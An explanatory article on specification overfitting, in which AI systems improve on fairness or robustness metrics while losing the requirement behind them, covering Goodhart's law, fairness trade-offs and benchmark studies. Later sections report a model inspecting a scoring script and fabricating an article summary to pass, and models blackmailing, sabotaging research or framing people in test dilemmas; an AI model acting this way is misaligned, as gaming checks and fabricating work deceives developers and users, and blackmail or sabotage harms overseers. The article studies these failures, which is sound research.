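# Specification overfitting: when AI systems improve on a metric and lose the requirement behind it

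## What specification overfitting is and how it relates to Goodhart's law

Specification overfitting is a failure that can occur when developers turn a broad requirement, such as fairness or robustness, into a score and then improve an AI system on that score. The score goes up, but the system gets worse at its main task, at meeting another requirement, or on the quality the score was meant to measure. Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) named the failure in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*. They were partly concerned with regulation, because the European Union's AI Act requires robustness in broad terms and leaves standards bodies to work out what developers have to measure.

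### From a requirement to a target

People want a robust image classifier, one that still recognises a stop sign when the photograph is dark or grainy, or when someone has altered a few pixels to trick it. In software engineering, this is a requirement. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) describes a requirement as a condition that should hold in the environment, outside the machine. A specification is the requirement narrowed until a programmer can build the machine from it without knowing anything more about the world. Jackson's earlier paper, *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, limited specifications to phenomena that the machine shares with its environment. A classifier shares pixel values with its environment, but not the weather or the intentions of the person who tampered with the image.

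A machine that meets Jackson's kind of specification should still bring about the requirement, but meeting a specification for fairness or robustness doesn't guarantee this. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) explains why in the case of fairness. Fairness is what social scientists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly. Researchers have to infer it from something they can observe, called a proxy, using assumptions about how the two are related, and those assumptions can be wrong.

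Jacobs and Wallach's clearest example comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use models to pick patients for programmes that offer extra care. The programmes should go to the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict costs instead, because costs are on record. A patient with poor access to care has lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access. Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected by one such model were Black, although Black Americans' health would suggest a higher share. Even a perfect prediction of costs would not have corrected this. Roth and colleagues extend the argument to robustness, which Jacobs and Wallach do not discuss.

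A proxy for robustness can take two forms in their scheme. An example-based specification is a set of test inputs chosen to probe the property, such as ordinary photographs with noise added, on which developers compute accuracy. People can write these inputs by hand, generate them with a template or another model, or alter or select items from existing data. A metric-based specification is a formula applied to the data already at hand, with no new examples needed. One such formula is the average size of the disturbance it takes to change the classifier's answer. Most fairness metrics are also of this kind and compare a statistic, such as the share of positive predictions, across groups of people. Both forms produce a number called the specification metric. Developers use this alongside the task metric, the main measure of success, which is usually accuracy on an ordinary test set of examples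 kept back from training but drawn from the same source.

The effect of a metric depends on how developers use it. They may only look at the score, which Roth and colleagues call "no optimization." Their example is CheckList, a set of tests for sorting language systems' mistakes into categories, with no proposal to train on the results. They also include comparisons of several systems that haven't been tuned to the metric. The category seems too broad if it still applies when someone uses the comparison to choose a system. Picking the top scorer out of fifty candidates selects for a high score just as training does, so it belongs with direct optimization.

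In direct optimization, the metric itself becomes the target. Developers add it to the loss function (the quantity that training minimises), or they train on examples drawn from the same pool as the test examples or made in the same way. Jacobs and Wallach describe a parallel in American school districts that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores and used the ratings to decide who kept a job. Some schools manipulated the scores, and teachers taught to the test.

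Indirect optimization targets a property that developers believe is related to the requirement, rather than the metric used to judge the system. For example, a developer might penalise a classifier during training for reacting sharply to small changes in its input, then measure its robustness with attacks that were not used in the penalty. This should be safer because any gain on the metric has to come from optimizing something else, but it depends on whether the property really is related to the requirement.

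### The definition and where it fails

Roth and colleagues state their working condition in words, and it translates easily into symbols. Let $f$ be the system before anyone optimizes the specification metric $S_i$, and $f'$ the system afterwards. Let $T$ be the task metric and $S_j$ any other specification metric, with higher values better throughout. Specification overfitting has occurred when

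$$S_i(f') > S_i(f) \quad \text{and} \quad \big[\, T(f') < T(f) \ \text{ or } \ S_j(f') < S_j(f) \ \text{for some } j \neq i \,\big].$$

Their simplest case is a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No attack can change that answer, so the classifier gets a perfect score on a stability metric. But with ten equally common classes, it gets only one image in ten right. $S_i$ is at its maximum while $T$ has collapsed, and anyone who reports both numbers will notice. The case depends on the choice of proxy, though, because the classifier would also have failed the robustness test if the developers had measured robustness as accuracy on disturbed images.

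The condition is narrower than the idea it is meant to capture. Roth and colleagues write of harm to "high-level requirements and task performance" in their abstract and to "the underlying goal or other metrics" in their conclusion. The working condition includes only $T$ and the $S_j$, all of which somebody must have chosen and computed, and not the requirement or goal itself. Suppose developers tune a hate-speech detector to do better on posts about one group, and it gets worse on posts about another. If they have a metric for the second group, the change meets the condition. If they have none, and posts about that group are too rare to move the average, the change looks like a clean improvement, even though this is the case one would most want to catch.

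Roth and colleagues address the practical side of this difficulty. They recommend reporting several metrics for the same requirement, such as results under different types of attack. They also recommend breaking the task metric down by subgroup, because an average can hide a large loss on rare cases behind a small gain on common ones. Adding metrics narrows the gap between what is measured and what is required, but can't close it, because each new metric is also a proxy.

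The condition also counts cases that it shouldn't. A hospital might knowingly give up half a point of accuracy to halve the difference in error rates between two groups of patients. Most people would call that a reasonable trade-off, but the condition counts it as specification overfitting. The formula doesn't set a threshold, weigh one metric against another or account for what the developers intended. The word "excessively" in the paper's abstract covers these considerations, but the formula has no equivalent. Some losses are also unavoidable, because certain fairness metrics are mathematically incompatible. An evaluator who computes twenty metrics will usually find one that has worsened by chance, so the most careful evaluations would find the most "overfitting".

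I think the sensible reading is that the condition describes a symptom.

A fall in $T$ or $S_j$ shows evaluators where to look. They still have to judge, by considering the requirement itself, whether the system has lost something that mattered, because no list of metrics can determine that.

### Three neighbouring failures

In ordinary overfitting, a model learns accidental patterns in its training data and then does badly on new data from the same source. The usual sign is low error in training and high error in testing. Specification overfitting can occur without this gap. For example, a classifier that gives every image the same label is exactly as stable on new images as on old ones, but that stability is useless. The two failures can occur together when developers train on examples built like the test, because the system can then learn the quirks of the test's template.

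Underspecification is close to the opposite problem, because the developers have demanded too little and left the rest to chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the word to a training procedure that could return many different models with equally good scores on the ordinary test set. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that fixes the starting values, and found that models with matching test scores behaved differently under stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

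The natural remedy is to test for the required behaviour and steer training towards it, but this is also how specification overfitting starts. Roth and colleagues point out that D'Amour and colleagues leave open what to do when specifications disagree and how to avoid overfitting to them. D'Amour and colleagues found that enforcing the desired behaviour need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test set. This finding also implies that if many models share the same $T$, optimizing $S_i$ can move developers from one of these models to another without changing $T$, even as properties that nobody measures shift. A steady task metric is therefore weak evidence that nothing has gone wrong.

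The last related problem is a wrong main objective. Booth and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how experts write reward functions, the scores that a reinforcement-learning system tries to maximise. The experts tended to rate how good each action was in each situation, but the learning algorithms maximise the total reward over time, so the reward functions often described the wrong task. In such cases $T$ itself is faulty, whereas specification overfitting can occur even when $T$ is sound.

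### Goodhart's law

The main text of the 2024 preprint by Roth and colleagues mentions reward hacking once, in a passage on reinforcement learning, and does not mention Goodhart's law or specification gaming. The comparisons below are an interpretation of their concept, not their claims.

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that patterns in statistics tend to break down when people start using them as a means of control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) divides the phenomenon into four variants according to what breaks the link between a goal $G$ and its proxy $M$.

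The regressional variant comes from noise. Let $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error. Selecting for high $M$ selects for high $G$ and also for lucky errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If goal and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, a system ten points above average on $M$ will on average be only five points above average on $G$. $G$ has still gone up, so this variant by itself explains exaggerated gains better than it explains losses. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same equation and finds that when extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, $M$ and $G$ become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so choosing the very best score does harm.

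Extremal Goodhart fits specification overfitting much better. In this form of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the range people have observed, but optimization pushes the system outside that range. Among ordinary classifiers, for example, a more stable one may well be more useful, but this relationship breaks down at the extreme, where the classifier never changes its answer.

The causal variant applies particularly to direct optimization. It occurs when someone intervenes to change the proxy but leaves the underlying outcome unchanged, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes the grades. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version closer to AI. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers are often long, but a model optimized against a score that rewards length will produce longer answers that are no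 better. Developers who train on examples from the test's own template run the same risk, because the score can rise without the model meeting the requirement any better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the perhaps legendary story of British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras. A company that tunes its product to a regulator's metric because certification depends on it would be acting like the breeders. Specification overfitting can arise this way, but the working condition does not require a second agent.

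Specification overfitting and Goodhart's law overlap, but neither contains the other. Goodhart's law, as Manheim and Garrabrant formalise it, concerns one goal and one proxy, and the failure is in how well the proxy tracks the goal. In specification overfitting, the damage can instead be to a different requirement. For example, accuracy might fall while a fairness metric remains an excellent measure of fairness, which meets the working condition without any Goodhart effect. A fairness metric might also stop tracking fairness while every other number holds steady, which is a pure case of Goodhart's law but does not meet the working condition.

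### Specification gaming

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that the model's developers or users did not intend. Many researchers call this reward hacking, though some use that term only for exploits during training.

Researchers built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something unintended. In one, the model had to complete a set of tasks and save its answers. One task was to summarize an article, but the file describing that task was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the scoring script, found that it checked only the format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist.

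Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models to see where such behaviour comes from. The second model in each pair was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from written-out reasoning. Averaged over the models, the relative increase was 43% in the non-coding settings and 301% in the coding ones. Some of the increase probably reflects greater ability rather than a greater tendency to cheat, since the earlier models often could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

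Like specification overfitting, the fabricated summary combines a high score with a lost requirement. But gaming is a property of an action, while specification overfitting is a change between two versions of a system. The models in these experiments gamed settings they had not been trained on, so the 32% to 170% figures show that training on one set of scores can make models more prone to exploit others. They do not measure how often developers overfit a fairness or robustness metric. Specification overfitting also does not require an agent that looks for loopholes. A developer can cause it in good faith by trying fifty configurations of a simple statistical model, which cannot plan, and keeping the one with the best fairness score.

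Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026), in *The Specification Paradox*, have since applied the term "Specification Overfitting" to AI-generated software that closely matches its written specification but does not meet users' needs, for instance because nobody mentioned a scenario when the requirements were written. Their specification is a document rather than a metric, and they support their claim with an argument but no experiment. However, their definition centres on the lost need, whereas Roth and colleagues' working condition refers only to other measurements.

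## How fairness and robustness metrics can improve while fairness and robustness do not

In an invented example, an employer receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In group A, 60 applicants are qualified, and in group B, 30 are. A selector that picks exactly these 90 people is 100% accurate. It also selects 60% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 30 percentage points in selection rates. The employer adopts this gap as its fairness metric and sets out to close it.

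One way is to take 45 people from each group, choosing qualified people first. The employer then turns away 15 qualified people in A and accepts 15 unqualified people in B. These 30 mistakes among 200 applicants lower accuracy to 85%. Another way is to take 30 qualified people from each group. B still gets 30 places, but the employer now turns away 30 qualified people in A, so accuracy is again 85%.

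| Selector | Selected from A and B | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Share of qualified people selected in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 and 30 | 100% | 30 points | 100% and 100% |
| 45 from each group | 45 and 45 | 85% | 0 | 75% and 100% |
| 30 from each group | 30 and 30 | 85% | 0 | 50% and 100% |

The fairness metric and accuracy do not distinguish the two adjusted selectors, although one gives B 15 extra places and the other helps nobody in B. The difference appears only in the last column, where a gap of 25 points opens in one case and 50 points in the other.

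### Fairness metrics that conflict

The employer's metric measures demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. The last column of the table measures equality of opportunity, which requires qualified people in each group to have the same chance of selection. Group calibration applies to systems that give each person a score between 0 and 1. It requires each score to match the share of people with that score who turn out to be qualified, in both A and B. For example, 70% of the people in A who score 0.7 should turn out to be qualified, and so should 70% of those in B.

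A useless system can satisfy demographic parity, equality of opportunity or calibration. Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions*, point out that a court could satisfy demographic parity by tossing a coin for each defendant. An employer who tossed a coin for each applicant would, on average, select half of the qualified people in each group, which satisfies equality of opportunity at an accuracy of 50%. If 60% of applicants in group A and 30% in group B are qualified, the employer could satisfy calibration by giving everyone in A a score of 0.6 and everyone in B a score of 0.3. Accepting everyone who scores above 0.5 would then admit all of A and nobody from B.

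*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal shares of qualified people. The conditions are that the score is calibrated within each group, that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and that unqualified people do too.

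The core of the proof is short. Let $p$ be the share of a group that is qualified, $x$ the average score of its qualified members and $y$ the average score of the others. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to $p$, so

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x).$$

For group A this means $y = 1.5\,(1-x)$, and for group B it means $y \approx 0.43\,(1-x)$. If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, the only solution is $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, a perfect predictor. Calibration rules out equal score distributions, the version of demographic parity that applies to scores, even when prediction is perfect, because calibrated scores average 0.6 in A and 0.3 in B.

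This conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Lopez-Paz and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to get a higher-risk label. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfied other metrics, including one closely related to calibration. Both could be right about the metrics they cited. Roth and colleagues see the incompatibility as evidence of different ideas about what fairness is, and further measurement will not settle that disagreement.

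### When the labels are biased

The example assumes that the people labeled "qualified" really are qualified. In practice the label might come from past managers' ratings, and if those managers were biased, lower measured accuracy may not mean the system is worse at identifying qualified people.

Suppose the managers overrated 15 people in A and underrated 15 in B, so that each group really has 45 qualified people. The selector that looked perfect makes 30 mistakes and has a true accuracy of 85%. A selector that takes 45 from each group could be right about everyone if it drops the 15 overrated people and adds the 15 underrated ones.

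That condition is hard to meet, because closing the gap gives the employer no information about which applicants the managers misjudged. If the employer randomly picks the 15 people to drop from A's supposedly qualified applicants and the 15 to add from B's supposedly unqualified ones, true accuracy falls to about 77% on average, even though the selection gap is still zero. Biased labels weaken the argument that fairness reduces accuracy, but they don't show that a given correction helps.

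In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) recommend that developers find out how measurement error in the label arises and look for an outcome whose error plausibly doesn't differ between groups. The model that predicted health costs instead of needs used a label whose error did differ between groups.

### Choosing a model by its fairness score

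Even with good labels and an agreed metric, a fairness score can be partly luck. A company that tries many models and reports the one with the smallest fairness gap may have found a model whose gap is small only on its test data. It could also do this on purpose. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) compares this way of choosing a model to p-hacking, in which researchers try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result.

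Researchers trained four types of model on mortgage data from Boston, using a software package that reduces the gap in selection rates between men and women. They repeated this over ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had an average gap of 20.1%, while the other three types averaged between 9.0% and 10.6%. But in the division where logistic regression did best, its gap was 6.7% and the others had gaps of 8.4% to 12.8%. A company that saw only this division would have picked logistic regression as the fairest type, even though it had the largest average gap.

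Black and colleagues searched for that division deliberately, so their result shows that the mistake is possible but is little evidence of how often it happens. The same reversal appeared in a German credit dataset, but the averages there were so close (8.1% to 9.2%) that the ranking means less.

The results of a second experiment are harder to attribute to chance. The models were trained on mortgage records from Suffolk County, which includes Boston, and then made predictions for a more rural area nearby. The gap grew for all four types of model, while their accuracy rose. For logistic regression, the gap grew from 8.7% to 30.6% and accuracy rose from 82% to 92%. A company that monitored only accuracy would have thought its models were improving.

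Plaintiffs in American discrimination cases are already expected to show that a disparity is more than random variation. Black and colleagues argue that companies should meet a similar standard when they claim that a model is fair.

### Heart disease and statins

The mortgage experiments show fairness gains that disappear on new data. Pfohl and colleagues found a fairness gain that held on the test data but left every group worse off, which is more troubling for users of fairness metrics.

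The study used American insurance records of patients aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had not taken statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Its models estimated each patient's risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease within ten years. Under clinical guidelines, doctors use such estimates to decide who should start statins, and 7.5% and 20% are important cut-offs.

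To judge the models, the researchers used net benefit, which puts the good and the harm done by treatment on one scale. In its standard form, for $N$ patients,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{N} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{N} \times \frac{t}{1-t},$$

where $t$ is the level of risk at which the expected good of treatment just balances the harm. Choosing $t$ = 7.5% implies that treating someone unnecessarily is about one-twelfth as bad as treating someone who needs it is good. At 20%, the ratio is one-quarter. Pfohl and colleagues adapted the formula to allow for the fact that statins prevent only some of the events. They assumed a relative reduction of 27.5%, which would take a patient from a risk of 20% to one of 14.5%.

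This reasoning explains why equal error rates can be a bad target. If the benefits and harms of treatment at a given risk are the same for everyone, the best cut-off is the same for every group, as long as the scores are calibrated in each group. A group with more heart disease will then have more patients above the cut-off, and usually higher true and false positive rates. In the model without a fairness penalty, Black patients had the highest true and false positive rates and Asian patients the lowest, in line with how common the disease was in each group.

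The researchers then added a penalty to the loss function for differences in these rates, based on a criterion called equalized odds, and strengthened the penalty in steps. The differences shrank towards zero, but the models became steadily worse at ranking patients by risk in every racial and ethnic group. Under a strong penalty, the scores bunched around the average, so the models overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and net benefit clearly fell for every group.

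A mild penalty did little damage and improved calibration, because the original model had somewhat overestimated risk. But adjusting the original model's cut-off to correct for the overestimate gave the same improvement. After this adjustment, no penalized model gave any group more net benefit than the ordinary model trained on everyone. Adjusting the cut-offs of the strongly penalized models recovered most of the lost net benefit but also brought back the differences in error rates that the penalty had removed.

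They therefore advise developers to build models that predict well and are calibrated for each group, and then to set cut-offs according to the treatment's benefits and harms. They explicitly assume that recorded outcomes are equally reliable across groups, that the clinic can treat everyone above the cut-off, and that treatment at a given risk is worth the same to each group. The advice is also limited by its reliance on calibration, because a model can be calibrated for a group and still be poor at identifying which patients in that group will fall ill, as the scores of 0.6 and 0.3 showed.

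*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes comparing each group's net benefit before and after a clinic introduces a model, and trying to raise the lowest. It also considers clinics with too few places for everyone who would benefit. There, raising the lowest group's net benefit may reduce the total, and the clinic has to choose which to prioritize.

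Ignoring group membership can do similar damage. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a diabetes model that leaves out race and ethnicity. Under this model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of white patients would be screened even though they could expect to be worse off for it.

### Robustness to corrupted images

Robustness metrics raise the same problem in a different form, because a finite list of disturbances has to represent everything that might go wrong. For years, the standard list for photographs was ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They took test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and applied 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and compression, at five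 strengths each. They asked developers not to train on the resulting 75 corruptions.

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues argued in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) that the usual way of testing on ImageNet-C underestimates how robust some systems are. The model stays fixed during the test, but a camera in fog takes many foggy pictures, which a system could use to adjust. When the researchers recalculated a few internal averages from the corrupted images, without using any labels, the error score of ResNet-50, a common model, fell from 76.7% to 62.2%. A poor score on ImageNet-C can therefore reflect a restriction in the test that wouldn't apply in use.

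In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie looked for the opposite mistake, scores that overstate robustness. Developers had been raising their scores with data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of ordinary photographs. The alterations were not among the 75 corruptions in ImageNet-C, so this looked like indirect optimization. The paper found that models tended to perform better when the alterations were more similar to the corruptions. Several recent augmentation methods did significantly worse on new corruptions generated to look unlike those in ImageNet-C, so part of the apparent progress in robustness was limited to corruptions like the ones in the benchmark.

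Both studies are from an earlier period of computer vision. Newer models are trained on enormous collections of web images, many of which are already blurred or compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues argue in *LAION-C* (2025) that high scores on ImageNet-C may therefore only show that a model saw similar corruptions in training. They designed a replacement test with six more unusual distortions. Current models found the test difficult, but the best of them matched or beat the best human observers, so recent gains in robustness can't all come from familiarity with the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

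### Language models

Some of this history has recurred in tests of language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined a simple fix for bias in hiring, instructing the model not to discriminate. Earlier studies had tested models on pairs of applications that differed only in signs of race or gender, such as names, and found that these instructions nearly eliminated bias.

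Karvonen and Marks kept the instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates rose from 2% to 11% for Mistral Small 24B. It reached 6% to 9% for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the leading commercial models in the study. All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent group changed.

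Their alternative was to change the model's internal activity. They found a direction $u$ in the model's activations that separates, for example, inputs about Black and white people, and the midpoint $b$ between the two groups along it. While the model runs, they replace each activation $v$ with

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u,$$

which moves every input to the midpoint and leaves the rest of the activation alone. The gaps usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%, even though the researchers had found the directions using artificial examples and tested them on real CVs. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the cost ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral Small to 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 model.

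All these hiring tests assume that the groups should get equal treatment. That is reasonable for hiring, but *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models rewarded models for ignoring group differences. A model could do well on those 32 and still wrongly say, as one version of Claude did, that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

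Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions in eight sets. In half of the questions, the right answer treats two groups differently. For example, a synagogue hiring an executive director may limit its search to Jewish candidates. In the other half, the groups should be treated alike. DiffAware is the share of the first half that a model answers correctly. CtxtAware falls when the model also treats the groups differently in the second half. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older benchmarks but rarely above 0.75 on the new metrics. Instructions to avoid bias lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, and some models changed correct factual answers to wrong ones. Instructions to focus more on group differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware.

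Some of the new questions are much easier to dismiss than the factual ones because they depend on contestable values, such as whether employers should make special efforts to recruit from underrepresented groups. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these questions depend on values, and they advise users to choose the question sets that suit their purpose and not to average scores across them.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. They asked ten models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether a situation called for different treatment before answering. On the four sets of value-based questions, this method had the highest DiffAware score of the five compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set.

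The first-step answers make this result less impressive. Different treatment was right in exactly half of the cases, but Llama-3 8B chose it in at least 98.9% of cases in every set. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 96.7% of recruitment questions and 10.6% of cultural appropriation questions. A model that always treats groups differently, and picks the right group when a difference is warranted, gets a perfect DiffAware score, so a higher score can come from replacing one blanket rule with another. Zhang and colleagues recognise that the shortcut has partly moved to the first step. When they supplied the correct first-step answers, the final answers hardly improved in two of the four sets.

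## Detecting the overfitting with tests held out of training

Developers can expose shortcuts, such as a blanket rule that happens to score well, by holding some tests back. They train the system on part of a test suite, then score it on tests of the same requirement that they did not use to train or choose the model. They also score it on the ordinary test set to check whether performance on the main task has dropped.

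The result depends on which tests developers hold back. If they shuffle a suite and set aside a random half, that half will contain near-copies of the tests used in training, often from the same template. A high score may then mean only that the system has learned the template. Developers can run a stricter check by withholding a whole kind of test, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie did when they tested image classifiers on corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C.

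### Training a hate-speech detector on its own tests

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) used this method to study specification overfitting, which they later helped name. They worked with a suite of 3,728 short messages for testing hate-speech detectors. The messages cover 29 "functionalities", each a specific thing a detector should get right, such as recognising hate despite a misspelling. The functionalities fall into 11 classes, such as negation and spelling variations.

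One study took BERT, a language model that is small by today's standards, and trained it on tweets that people had marked as hateful or not. The study then trained the model further on HateCheck with one functionality left out, tested it on that functionality, and repeated this for all 29. It did the same for each class and for each of the seven groups of people that the messages target.

Accuracy rose on the withheld functionalities and the withheld groups. One model learned to recognise a hateful message about men, a group that HateCheck doesn't cover. But when a whole class was withheld, accuracy on it fell slightly, by an amount that chance could easily explain (p = 0.72 and p = 0.17 for models that started from two different collections of tweets). The models had mostly learned things that carried over to closely related tests.

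Scores on ordinary tweets fell by a statistically significant amount. One of the tweets was a harmless request for a scholarship, typed with spaces between the letters. The model's estimated probability that it was harmless fell from 98% to 1% after the extra training. HateCheck includes spaced-out messages because people use spacing to evade filters, and all of them are hateful, so the model had apparently learned to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. Finding this mistake required ordinary data, because HateCheck has no harmless messages typed this way and no way of dividing it up could have exposed the problem.

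Some of the drop may have occurred simply because the models lost some of what they had learned about tweets. In the last stage of training, they trained only on HateCheck, whose short, artificial sentences look little like tweets.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Their next study could separate these explanations better, because it also tried mixing ordinary data into the later training. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, used CheckList suites for three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting questions that mean the same thing, and answering questions about a passage. Their method, BELUGA, trains a model many times with different parts of the suite withheld and combines the results in a single score,

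$$G = \frac{2\, s_{\text{suite}}\, s_{\text{ordinary}}}{s_{\text{suite}} + s_{\text{ordinary}}},$$

where $s_{\text{suite}}$ is the average pass rate across functionalities and $s_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the score on the ordinary test set. This is the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A model that passes 90% of the suite but gets 4% of ordinary questions right has a simple average of 47% and a $G$ of about 8%.

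The paper gives $G$ and the ordinary score, and rearranging the formula recovers the pass rates. The table shows the recovered rates for reading comprehension, where an answer counts toward the ordinary score only if it matches a reference answer exactly.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Pass rate on functionalities used in training | Pass rate on withheld functionalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 84.58% | none used | about 56% |
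| Ordinary data, then the suite | 3.82% | about 90% | about 45% |
| Ordinary data, then the suite, using Fish | 84.03% | about 98% | about 58% |
| Ordinary data and the suite mixed | 85.45% | about 98% | about 54% |
| Ordinary data, then a mixture | 83.41% | about 97% | about 58% |

In the second row, the model has almost stopped answering ordinary questions correctly, while its pass rate on the kinds of test it trained on has risen from about 56% to about 90%. Luz de Araujo and Roth read the outputs of models that had collapsed this way and found what they call degenerate solutions. Some tests in the suite check only that the answer stays the same when someone adds a typo to the question, so a model can pass them by always answering with the first word of the passage, a full stop or nothing at all. The models gave such answers to these tests and to ordinary questions, but they answered the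 suite's template-written questions almost perfectly.

This resembles the classifier that gives every image the same label, but here the useless behaviour appears only on some inputs. Something similar happened in sentiment analysis when the researchers trained a model only on tests that compare its predictions before and after a change to the text. The model labelled 95% of ordinary film reviews as negative, although only 47% were negative. On the test suite's sentences with fixed labels, it labelled fewer than 1% as negative, although 43% were.

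Three of the eight training methods tried on the suite alone avoided the collapse in reading comprehension, keeping ordinary accuracy above 83%, while the other five ended below 4%. One of the three was Fish, an algorithm that treats each functionality as a separate environment and favours changes to the model that help in several environments at once. Plain training also avoided the collapse when the training data included ordinary examples, with accuracy of 83% to 85%. Fish did worse (70.50%) when the researchers mixed the ordinary data with the suite from the start, probably because it treated the ordinary data as just one more environment and trained the model on too little of it.

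The last column of the table shows that hardly any of the improvement extended to kinds of test left out of training. Fish and the mixtures preserved ordinary accuracy, but their pass rates on withheld functionalities were 54% to 58%, against 56% for a model that had never trained on the suite. A developer who looked only at the other two columns would see steady accuracy and a pass rate that had risen from 56% to 98%, and would reasonably conclude that the model had become more reliable.

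Results were much better for sentiment analysis. Mixing the data raised the pass rate on withheld functionalities from about 61% to about 91%, and accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. With whole classes withheld, the pass rate was still about 71%. So training on tests can teach a model some of the requirement, but developers can't use those same tests to check whether it did.

Held-out scores can also be too pessimistic. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but swapping the names in "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" changes the meaning. A model trained only on questions like the first may learn that the order of names never matters, and then fail every question like the second. A model trained on the full suite would see both kinds, so part of this failure comes from how the researchers divided the tests. They still advised against training on behavioural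 tests with the methods of the time.

### Training Claude not to misbehave

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into the same problem with a much larger system. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to reduce misconduct in fictional dilemmas where a model can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across these three tests.

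The researchers first tried direct optimization. They generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and trained the model on them. Misconduct fell only to 15%. They then added instructions, such as to be open and respect rules, to get better responses, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, while the earlier ones had often just ignored the chance to misbehave. Misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

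Training on dilemmas resembling the tests produced a low misconduct rate on those tests, but no matching improvement on a held-out assessment, an automated audit that covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't report that the audit results got worse, so the finding doesn't meet Roth and colleagues' working condition, which requires some other metric to fall. Kutasov and colleagues still consider this kind of training risky, because it made the misconduct rate on the tests a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

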